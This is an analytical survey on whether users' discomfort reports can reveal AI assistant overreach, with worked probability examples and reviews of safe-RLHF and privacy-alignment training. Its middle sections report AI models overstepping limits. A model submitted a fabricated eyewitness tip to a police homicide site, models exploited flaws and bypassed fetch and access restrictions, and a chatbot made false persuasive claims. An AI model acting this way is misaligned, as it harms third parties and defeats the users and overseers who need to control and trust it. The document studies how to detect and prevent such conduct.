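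Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks creepiness is a bad guide altogether. In an interview for The Markup's *Why Privacy Matters* (2022), Richards called it "over-inclusive" because people find many good things creepy at first, such as eating raw fish. It is also "under-inclusive", Richards said, because people never see some of the worst practices, such as secret social scoring, and learn only that they didn't get the mortgage. Richards also called it "malleable" because powerful companies can change what people find creepy, as Richards says Facebook has done by making surveillance seem normal. The chapter *What Privacy Isn’t*, from Richards's book, calls relying on such reactions "a trap".

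The first two objections are that people sometimes find harmless practices creepy and sometimes feel no discomfort at real violations. These objections refute the view Richards is targeting, that creepiness defines a privacy violation, but they are weaker against using creepiness as one clue among several. An unreliable clue can still be useful, provided that nobody treats a lack of discomfort as proof of safety.

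Malleability is the more serious objection, because it also applies to the norms a developer would use to check the reports. Hartzog et al. (2024) argue that people get used to small intrusions and become resigned to them. Because the law looks to people's expectations to decide what counts as a violation, it excuses more and more as those expectations shift. Eriksson and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people with more experience of a personal use of AI typically found it more acceptable (a median correlation of 0.34). But the survey took place at one point in time, and people may use what they already accept.

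Richards also rejects contextual integrity as an account of privacy and says that privacy is about power. Nissenbaum anticipates part of this criticism. She grants that critics may call her trust in settled norms naïve, because powerful people may have settled them, and hopes that evaluating the norms will expose such cases. Developers should therefore ask more than whether users accept a practice. If every assistant read every bank account and users accepted it, this could still defeat the purpose of banking by making people afraid to pay for a doctor by card.

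### Harmless oddities and disgust

Psychological research supports the charge that creepiness covers too much. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the Nature of Creepiness*, surveyed 1,341 people and proposed that the feeling is anxiety about whether there is anything to fear. Participants rated clowns as the creepiest occupation and also rated taxidermists and funeral directors highly, though few people in these jobs are dangerous. Philosophical accounts face the same problem. Bernstein and Nolan, in *Creeped Out*, want their account to cover examples as different as a clown doll at the back of a refrigerator and a stranger hovering over a woman's drink, though only the stranger is doing something that needs to be stopped.

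If ambiguity causes the discomfort, it makes sense to treat the discomfort as a reason to look more closely. A person standing near someone's drink may turn out to be a waiter. Investigating a mistaken suspicion does little harm, but anyone who punishes on suspicion alone will punish many people who are unsettling but harmless, such as clowns.

An older dispute about disgust raises the same question. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that revulsion can express wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he thought they were not always right to. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued against this view in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She wrote that disgust is about contamination more than harm, and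 that majorities have long directed it at Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste. She thought indignation was a better basis for law, because an indignant person can point to a wrong or a harm that others can assess.

Unease about an assistant is not quite disgust, but both arguments still apply. Kass's argument is a reason not to discard a report just because the user can't explain it, since people often sense that a norm is broken before they can state it. But following Nussbaum, the developer should not act on the report until someone can explain it. Asking what the assistant used, for what purpose and on what terms helps turn a vague reaction into a complaint that other people can check. If these questions don't produce such a complaint, the developer can keep the report and look for similar ones, without yet counting it as overreach.

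The same method can expose prejudice. Suppose the assistant suggests staying with a cousin and his husband, and the user reports that this felt wrong. If the user would have had no objection to a cousin and his wife, the report is a false alarm, because the assistant's conduct is the same in both cases. But a difference between groups doesn't always come from prejudice. The women in Langer and König's street experiment who were more uneasy with a male stranger at night may well have had more reason to be.

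### Whose discomfort counts

Groups may disagree less than their general attitudes suggest. Martin and Nissenbaum compared "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", three categories from the privacy researcher Alan Westin. People's category affected their judgments little compared with the details of the vignettes. Even the unconcerned said on average that the vignettes did not meet their privacy expectations, and people in all three categories had a similar idea of what counts as a violation. Agreement among Americans may not extend to other countries. Researchers can test this by giving the same vignettes to people in each country. Vitak et al. (2023) ran such a survey in the United States and the Netherlands, and Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, ran one in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom.

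Individuals still differ a great deal. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, differences between the uses of AI accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. Flemings and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that asks for a phone number with a booking, which most people find acceptable but someone who rarely shares data may refuse. A general norm can set the default, but a user who wants stricter treatment of their own information should get it, even if no one else does. The assistant breaks no general norm the first time it gives out the number, but it oversteps if it does so after the user has told it not to.

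Averages can also hide a small group with much more at stake. Suppose an assistant tells relatives when a user will arrive, and 50 of its 1,000 users have left an abusive partner who is still in touch with the family. If 40 of those 50 object and 19 of the other 950 do, the feature looks popular because only 5.9% of users have objected, even though 80% of the people it could endanger have. The developer should look at who is objecting and what could happen to them before comparing the total with a threshold.

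Some of the people affected are not users. If an assistant reads a cousin's private messages at the user's request, the cousin has no way to report discomfort, and the user's comfort doesn't waive the cousin's claim to privacy. A developer could describe the case in a vignette and ask people to imagine being the cousin, which would give at least some weight to someone the ratings and reports leave out.

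## How much overreach the reports catch

A user who reports overreach has noticed what the assistant did, minded it, and taken the trouble to say so. The share of overreach that reports catch is therefore roughly

P(report | overreach) = P(notice) × P(mind | notice) × P(report | mind)

The three shares multiply, so the result can be low even when each share is fairly high. Suppose the trip assistant reads users' bank accounts without permission. If 60% of users notice, 60% of those mind, and 60% of those report it, the developer hears about only 22% of the cases. There is some evidence on each step, though most of it comes from websites and apps rather than AI assistants.

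### Pressure too mild to notice

People can't notice data overreach that leaves no sign, but they can also miss pressure applied in front of them. The best evidence comes from research on *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered American adults a data protection and identity theft plan. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced mild dark patterns, such as a button that recommended accepting. A third faced aggressive ones, such as having to sit through screens about identity theft before declining. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception at the end, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

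In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) gives the share of each group that signed up:

| Group | Signed up | Signed up, counting people who quit as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

If sign-ups for the plain offer show how many people wanted it, the design caused about 15 of every 26 sign-ups in the mild group. But Luguri and Strahilevitz found that only the aggressive designs put people in a worse mood and provoked a backlash. A developer relying on discomfort reports would probably have missed the mild designs, even though they more than doubled sign-ups.

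Even the aggressive group's answers may understate how annoyed people were, because anyone who quit early never reached the closing questions about mood and how free people had felt to refuse. Judging by the last two columns, roughly 12% of that group quit, compared with a few per cent of the mild group. A developer who surveys only users who finish a session would also miss the answers of some of its unhappiest users.

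Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild designs, so the overreach that reports miss may affect less educated users more.

Mild influence overreach by an assistant could look much like this. If the itinerary lists the aunt as "recommended" and mentions the sister in a footnote, some users will visit the aunt without feeling pushed. The comparison isn't exact, since some of the extra people who signed up for the plan may have been glad they did, and users often ask an assistant for a recommendation. But the experiment shows that a design can change what people do without upsetting them.

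### Habituation and resignation

People can also notice something, feel uneasy about it and decide that it doesn't matter. *Users feel both creeped out, unworried over online privacy* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2016) describes a study in which Chanda Phelan, Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick interviewed 37 students who had installed a browser extension in exchange for course credit. The extension logged their visits to social media and other websites.

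Phelan and colleagues distinguished *intuitive concern*, a gut feeling about an intrusion, from *considered concern*, a more deliberate assessment of its risks and benefits. A student could find the extension creepy, conclude that it posed little risk and keep it, though some unease might remain. The students were also fairly relaxed about government surveillance, which they saw as inevitable and unlikely to affect them.

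Some users don't complain because they have weighed the risks and found them small. They may be right, and a report based on their first reaction would then have been a false alarm. Others consider surveillance inevitable and have concluded only that objecting is pointless. A developer could tell the two groups apart by asking, "If you could stop this easily, would you?" A user who says yes but has never complained is probably resigned.

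In *Still Creepy After All These Years* (2022), Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues asked 751 people about scenarios in which apps invaded their privacy. Discomfort could make people less willing to use an app, but other factors weakened the effect, including how unclear the threat was. The researchers argue that this discomfort is becoming a normal part of using apps.

Neither study followed people long enough to measure how quickly discomfort fades, which affects how much overreach the reports catch. Suppose 40% of users report the assistant the first time it reads their bank account without permission, and each later reading draws 80% as many reports as the one before. Only about 5% of users would report the tenth reading (0.4 × 0.8⁹). Over all ten, users would report about 18% of the readings, and the decline in reports would make the assistant look as if it had improved.

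To check for this, a developer could compare how new and long-standing users react to the same action. If 40% of new users still object, the conduct has not become more acceptable. Some of the difference between the groups would arise because the users who minded most had left, so the developer should also count how many users withdraw access to their accounts or stop using the product.

### Discomfort that people keep to themselves

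Evidence on the last step, from minding something to reporting it, comes from Instagram. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later advised Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about the problem in October 2021. About half of Instagram users had said in a survey that they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days, he wrote, but only about 1% of those people had reported it. Béjar described the email to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, and states suing Meta have cited it in court.

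If about 1% of the trip assistant's uneasy users reported their discomfort, 100 reports would represent about 10,000 uneasy users. If 60% of users noticed the bank reading and 60% of those minded, the developer would receive reports in about 0.36% of cases, or roughly one in 280.

An assistant's developer might do better than Instagram. Bad experiences on Instagram often come from other users, and the reporting form was designed for content that breaks the company's rules, so many people may have thought their experience didn't qualify. Béjar wanted Instagram to make it easier to report what had happened, for example by letting teenagers flag a message as an unwanted advance. The assistant's developer can go further by asking a random sample of users, so they don't have to find a form or decide whether their complaint is serious enough.

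Sampling doesn't help much if few people answer, though. If 10% of the sample responds and the angriest users are the most likely to do so, the answers will exaggerate discomfort. The developer can get some idea of how much by sending reminders and checking whether people who answer late are calmer than people who answer at once.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

All three steps assume that the person affected is using the assistant. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

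Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model wrote a made-up eyewitness account of a real killing. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A false witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, and it breaks ordinary norms regardless of the instructions.

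Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

A discomfort report could not have caught this, because there was no user in the session and the police didn't know there was anything to complain about. When they found out, they objected publicly, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

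The false tip was not the only such action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds that it found during tests and internal work:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

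Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. An earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute had more serious results. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so we can't infer from this rate how often the model would overstep in ordinary use.

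Searching logs can reveal overreach that no one can report, but only if the search covers the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic checked them in August, it found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected by a first pass and found the same four cases and no others as severe.

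Developers could also give outsiders a way to complain. If the trip assistant identified itself when it phoned the airport, the person who answered could tell the company that the call was a nuisance. This depends on the assistant being open about what it is. The false tip read like a message from a human witness, so even a suspicious police officer would have had no reason to contact Anthropic.

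### Telling people what happened before asking

The most direct way to catch hidden overreach is to show users what the assistant did, then ask how they feel about it. After the trip, the app could list the bank reading, the phone call and the choice of relative, and ask about each. The list should come from the system's logs, because an assistant that has overstepped may not describe its actions accurately.

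However, telling people about an action can itself make them uneasy. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were sometimes uncomfortable with inferences that ChatGPT may never have made. A line reading "The assistant accessed your bank account at 14:02" could alarm a user who had asked it to do so.

The developer can measure this effect by also telling people about proper actions, as in this example with invented figures:

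| | Report rate for overreach | Report rate for proper actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| After disclosure | 60% | 20% | 3 |

With disclosure, the reports catch six times as much overreach, but each report is weaker evidence. If 1% of actions are overreach, the share of reports that are correct falls from 4.8% to 2.9%. Disclosure may still be worthwhile for a developer who wants to find as many cases as possible and can check many reports. If disclosure instead raised the report rates for overreach and for other actions by the same factor, the developer would catch more overreach and the share of correct reports would stay the same.

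Some of the extra unease is justified. A user who gets upset on learning that the AI read their bank data without authorisation is reacting to real overreach they hadn't known about. Only the unease about proper actions is a side effect of the method.

Disclosure also does little for people who have become resigned, since they already know what is happening. It would probably help with mild pressure only if the list used plain wording, such as "the assistant left the sister out" rather than "optimised the family visit".

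### Asking once the outcome is known

A developer can also wait to ask for feedback until users know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the chatbot, one on feedback given at the end of the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer discovering whether the television really had 8K resolution. Another language model played the customers, gave the feedback and simulated the outcomes.

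The difference between the two kinds of feedback is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot has convinced the customer that there is a 90% chance the television is suitable, its expected value to them is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If the television lacks 8K resolution, its actual value is −1, whatever the chatbot says. A more persuasive chatbot can still get a higher immediate rating, so training on those ratings rewards persuasion even when the claims are false. In one example, the chatbot trained this way told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The other version correctly said that none did.

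Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 real people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, and Liang and colleagues counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
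|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants initially rated the two chatbots as equally good, but their later ratings of the two differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a participant's first rating did not reliably correlate with the true value of their decision.

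The later ratings were still ordinary satisfaction ratings, with no question about creepiness or intrusion. Approval ratings may therefore miss some overreach because they are collected too soon. If a developer can find the same overreach by asking "How satisfied are you?" a week later, a separate question about discomfort may add little. A fair test of discomfort reports should compare them with both immediate and late ratings.

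The method worked here because the outcome was a plain fact and the researchers revealed it to every buyer. People who adopt false beliefs during a conversation and rate it highly, as some did in Sharma and colleagues' data, may never learn that those beliefs are false.

Late ratings, like regret, also depend on luck. A user whose flight is three hours late may be glad of a lounge pass that the assistant bought without asking. When overreach turns out well, a late satisfaction rating is as misleading as an early one, so the developer needs to ask about the action itself.

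### Labelling overreach independently

To measure how much overreach the reports catch, a researcher needs sessions independently labeled for overreach. One source is Qu and colleagues' benchmark for coding agents, which has 500 scenarios and covers about 7,500 runs across four agent products. Each scenario is a harmless request with opportunities to overstep.

Each scenario contains "traps", which are actions outside the scope of the request, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. Qu and colleagues tested every scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour. They kept a scenario only if the task could be done without triggering any trap and the cautious script triggered fewer traps than the overeager one.

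During a run, the software records the agent's commands and built-in tool use, and compares the files before and after. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent triggered a trap. The average rate of overreach was 10.8%, but it varied widely, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

A human checked 50 of the runs. The rules caught all the overreach the human found (a recall of 1.00), but only 76% of the runs they labelled as overreach were actually overreach (the precision). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73. All the mistakes came from one of the 24 types of scenario, so a researcher could leave that type out.

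It would be worth doing, because wrong labels make discomfort reports look worse than they are. Suppose people report 40% of real overreach and 5% of proper conduct. If only 76 of 100 labelled cases are real, the apparent catch rate is

0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 5% = 31.6%

No users took part in the benchmark, so a researcher would have to show people the requests and results and ask them for an approval rating and a discomfort report. To measure the effect of disclosure, some participants should see only the finished work, and others should also see a list of what the agent did.

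The benchmark also works only when someone can list the forbidden actions in advance, and Qu and colleagues say it can miss overreach in which the agent only says something. The choice of relative in the itinerary is overreach of that kind. For such cases, researchers would need human judges who know what the user asked for and haven't seen the user's ratings.

### What a report is worth when overreach is rare

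Most reports can be wrong even if users report overreach much more often than proper conduct. Suppose a developer has 10,000 sessions, of which 1% (100) contain overreach. Users report discomfort in 40% of those and in 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 40 true reports and 495 false ones, so 7.5% of the 535 reports are correct.

The developer then uses follow-up questions to check the reports against norms. Suppose this keeps 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. About 32 true and 50 false reports remain, so 39% of those are correct. But the share of overreach caught falls from 40% to 32%.

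In general, if a share π of sessions contain overreach, and users report a share c of those and a share f of the others, the proportion of correct reports is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

The result depends heavily on how common overreach is (π). The table varies only π, and its last row uses the average rate from Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

| Sessions with overreach | Correct reports | Correct after follow-up |
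|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 of 504 (0.8%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
| 1% | 40 of 535 (7.5%) | 32 of 82 (39%) |
| 10.8% | 432 of 878 (49%) | 346 of 390 (89%) |

An experiment that plants overreach in a tenth or more of its sessions could therefore make discomfort reports look far more accurate than they would be in a real product. Researchers should publish c and f separately, so that developers can calculate the result for their own rate of overreach. The 40%, 5%, 80% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured them for an AI assistant.

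The 40% figure is probably too high for reports that users volunteer. It would require about 74% of users to pass each of the three steps from noticing to reporting, and on Instagram only about 1% passed the last step.

A developer can also judge reports in groups. Suppose a new feature always reads the bank account without permission, and 50 of the 10,000 sessions use it. At the same report rates, the developer would expect about 20 reports from those sessions, compared with 2 or 3 if the feature were harmless. Grouping the reports by feature would make that difference obvious. Discomfort reports are therefore much better at revealing repeated overreach than a single strange action such as the false police tip.

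### Comparing reports with ratings and checking the silent sessions

A researcher can test whether discomfort reports add anything to approval ratings by fitting two models to sessions labelled for overreach. One predicts overreach from the ratings alone, and the other from the ratings and the reports together. If the second model predicts overreach better in sessions not used to fit either model, the reports add information that the ratings lack.

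Suppose the 10,000 sessions divide up like this:

| Rating | Discomfort report | Overreach | Proper conduct | Share with overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Yes | 10 | 300 | 3.2% |
| Thumbs-down | No | 5 | 690 | 0.7% |
| Thumbs-up | Yes | 30 | 195 | 13.3% |
| Thumbs-up | No | 55 | 8,715 | 0.6% |

The ratings alone would hardly help the developer find overreach, which occurs in 1.5% of thumbs-down sessions and 0.9% of thumbs-up sessions. If reviewers had time to check 225 sessions, they would find about three cases of overreach by choosing thumbs-down sessions at random, and 30 by choosing all the sessions with both a thumbs-up and a discomfort report.

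In this example, a report from a satisfied user is about four times as strong as evidence of overreach as one from a dissatisfied user, because users who dislike the whole answer complain about many things. Real data might differ, but a researcher should check each combination of rating and report.

The researcher should run the same comparison with an automatic search of the logs. If software can already find the 40 reported cases, asking users about their discomfort isn't worth the trouble, at least for those cases. The reports would be most valuable for overreach that is hard to detect automatically, such as when the AI makes a decision that the user wanted to make.

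The hardest thing to measure is how much overreach the reports miss. In the example, 9,465 sessions have no report, and 60 of them contain overreach. A random sample of 500 would contain about three of the 60 on average, but there is roughly a 4% chance that it would contain none, and a researcher might then conclude that the reports had caught all the overreach.

Researchers can find more cases for the same number of sessions reviewed by sampling heavily where overreach is likely. Suppose 1,465 of the silent sessions involved private accounts or actions in the outside world, and that these contain 50 of the 60 cases. A sample of 500 from this group would include about 17 cases. The researchers would also take a smaller sample from the other 8,000 sessions and weight the results by the size of each group, because otherwise the estimate would leave out the remaining ten cases.

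When reviewers find overreach in a session the user didn't report, they should ask the user why. A user who didn't know the assistant had read their bank account needs better disclosure, while one who minded but couldn't find the form needs a simpler way to complain. A third might say they knew and were happy for the assistant to do it. The session should still be labeled overreach if the assistant had no permission at the time, but the assistant could reasonably offer to read the account for that user's next trip.

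## Putting discomfort into preference learning

A developer who has collected discomfort reports can also train the assistant to cause fewer of them. No published work appears to train a language model on reports of creepiness. The closest examples train on users' heart reactions and on judgements about harm or privacy, and a developer could adapt their methods to discomfort.

### Subtracting predicted discomfort

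The simplest method uses a *discomfort model*, which predicts discomfort reports and is separate from the reward model. It takes a response and returns d, the estimated probability that the user would report discomfort. The developer then trains the assistant on the combined score

r − λd

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets how heavily discomfort counts.

Suppose the trip assistant can respond in two ways. Response A reads the user's bank account and fills in the budget, with r = 1.2 and d = 0.30. Response B asks the user for a figure first, with r = 0.8 and d = 0.05. A leads by 0.4 on reward but has 0.25 more predicted discomfort, so B scores higher only when

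0.25λ > 0.4, or λ > 1.6

At λ = 1, A wins by 0.90 to 0.75. At λ = 2, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

This is easy to add to ordinary preference learning, and it makes the tradeoff explicit. But the developer can't tell from the method itself that λ should be above 1.6. The right value also changes with the reward model, because a model fitted to more consistent raters gives larger reward differences between the same two responses.

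A single λ also has to work for every kind of action. If phoning the airport adds 0.1 to the reward and the user's surprise at the call adds 0.1 to predicted discomfort, the assistant will stop phoning once λ passes 1. A developer who sets λ at 2 to protect bank accounts would therefore also prevent a call that most users welcome.

The predictions depend on what users knew when they reported. If few users had noticed the bank reading, the discomfort model might predict a d of only 0.07 for A. The gap between A and B would shrink to 0.02, and B would win only if λ exceeded 20. The developer would do better to train the discomfort model on reports from users who had seen a list of what the assistant did.

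Meta has tried a fixed weight with a positive signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a response. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

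| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. A penalty on discomfort would probably reduce helpfulness too, although these figures don't show by how much.

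The goodbyes appeared because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. A discomfort model could make a similar mistake by learning to react to any mention of a bank account, whether or not the assistant had permission to read the account.

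### Capping average discomfort

Han and colleagues suggest that a constraint might have worked better than adding the scores together. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, had already used a constraint to limit harmful answers. They asked raters to judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, so that raters didn't have to weigh helpfulness against harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a "cost model" on the harm judgements.

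With a discomfort model in place of the cost model, the objective is

maximise E[r] subject to E[d] ≤ τ

E means the average over users' requests and the assistant's responses, and τ is the highest average discomfort the developer will accept. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the assistant's starting point.

To solve this, the training process adjusts λ as it goes along. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined score in a form that, for discomfort, would be r − λ(d − τ). For any given λ, the term λτ is the same for every response, so this ranks A and B exactly as r − λd does. The difference is that λ, now called a *multiplier*, rises when average discomfort is above the cap and falls when it is below. A simple rule for updating it is

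new λ = λ + η(average d − τ)

where η is the step size and λ never goes below zero.

Let the cap be 0.10, the step size 1 and the starting λ 1. The assistant prefers A, so average discomfort is 0.30 and λ rises by 0.20 in each round. Once λ passes 1.6, the assistant switches to B. Average discomfort drops to 0.05, and λ falls by 0.05 a round until A wins again. The multiplier ends up hovering around 1.6, and the assistant chooses A about a fifth of the time, because

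0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the value 1.6. A cap is also easier to discuss than a weight, because people unfamiliar with reward models can understand "no more than one trip in ten should make a user uneasy."

Dai and colleagues used this method to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model, over three rounds. Human evaluators found its answers more helpful and less harmful afterwards, and adjusting the multiplier worked better than fixing the balance in advance. However, the raters were judging harm visible in the text, such as advice on becoming a serial killer, and could not have seen that an assistant had read a bank account.

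Researchers still use the method. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a very small language model and caps the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. A method like that might let a developer tighten a limit on discomfort without retraining the assistant.

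The main weakness is that the cap applies to an average, so it doesn't protect every user. In the example, the assistant still reads the bank account on a fifth of trips. Dai and colleagues started from the stricter goal that no answer should be harmful, but replaced it with a cap on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every answer.

An average can also hide a few very bad cases. If one version of an assistant has d = 0.05 for each of 100 responses, and another has d = 0 for 95 responses and d = 1 for five, both average 0.05, but the second is certain to upset five people. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing whole distributions. Its method sorts the responses of the new model and of a reference model by cost, then compares the two lists at each position from best to worst.

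Their basic measure adds up the positions where the new model does better and leaves out those where it does worse. It would count the second version's 95 small improvements over the first but not the five disasters. The method lets the developer prevent this by giving extra weight to the worst positions. Chittepu and colleagues found that their models were less harmful than ones trained with Safe RLHF, and about as helpful.

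### Facebook's "bad for the world" model

Facebook has deployed a model trained on users' misgivings, although it ranked posts and did not train a language model. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), reports that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be called "bad for the world". The company trained a model to predict which posts users would describe that way and moved those posts down in people's feeds.

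In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that covered more posts but demoted them less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce how often or how long they used Facebook, and the company approved it. A spokesman said Facebook never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

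Unlike the click data, the survey showed that people could open a post, spend time on it and still think it was bad for the world.

But Facebook chose the strength of the penalty largely by its effect on use. Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and maximizes helpfulness within that limit. Facebook did nearly the reverse, accepting however much bad content remained once the penalty no longer reduced use. An assistant's developer would face the same temptation if a lower cap on discomfort reduced use, so it should set the cap before seeing that effect.

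### Training on judged norms

Penalising predicted discomfort also discourages harmless but unusual behaviour, and it misses intrusions that users don't notice or no longer mind. A developer can instead show the assistant's behaviour to uninvolved people, ask them whether it was appropriate, and train on their answers.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this for information that AI agents share with others. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to email a foundation to request a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from the organisation's bank account. GPT-5.5 wrote the email but also told the foundation the account balance. The user had asked the agent to look at the account, so only sharing the balance was overreach.

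Three language models generated the scenarios and the competing responses. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair of responses only if all three models agreed that at least one of the two leaked sensitive information. This left 1,350 pairs, and they set aside 200 for testing. They then collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each annotator marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something needed for the task. Annotators also chose the better response and explained their choice in writing.

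Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. The formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of responses. Two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²), so the observed agreement of 75.8% is barely better than chance. Annotators also couldn't see everything the agent had found, and mostly judged what one response left out by comparing it with the other. The leak labels are therefore much more reliable for training than the omission labels.

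Tamber and colleagues' preferred method uses a language model as a judge and gives it the annotations to read. For each training scenario:

1. The assistant writes four new responses.
2. The judge reads the scenario, the two original responses and everything the annotators wrote about them.
3. It compares the new responses two at a time, on a scale from −2 to +2, and does so in both orders in case it favours whichever comes first.
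4. Each response's reward is its average margin over the other three. One that wins by 2, wins by 1 and loses by 1 gets (2 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

An assistant could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing, so a response shorter than half the average length of the two originals loses up to four points.

The judge was a copy of the same small model that Tamber and colleagues were training, so the assistant wasn't simply learning from a more capable model. Without the annotations or further training, the same judge made the assistant worse. They also trained a separate reward model on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. It predicted the preferred response for 77% to 83% of test pairs, but it did not see the annotators' explanations.

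### Matching forbidden words

An earlier method, CI-RL, does without human judgements. Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for including certain strings of text and penalise it for including others. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the formula:

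R = (share of required keywords present) − (share of restricted keywords present)

A response in the wrong format gets −1. Suppose the trip assistant emails a hotel. The email should include the dates and the number of guests, but not the user's balance of $5,200 or a payment to a clinic. An email with both required items and the balance scores 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the assistant writes "just over five thousand dollars" instead of "$5,200", the email scores 1, even though the hotel still learns roughly what the balance is.

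GPT-4 wrote the examples and the lists, and 590 examples were enough for training. On 73 test examples, the share of responses that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B and from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Like the reward, the test checked for keywords, so it would also have missed a paraphrased balance. But Lan and colleagues report that the gains carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate privacy test.

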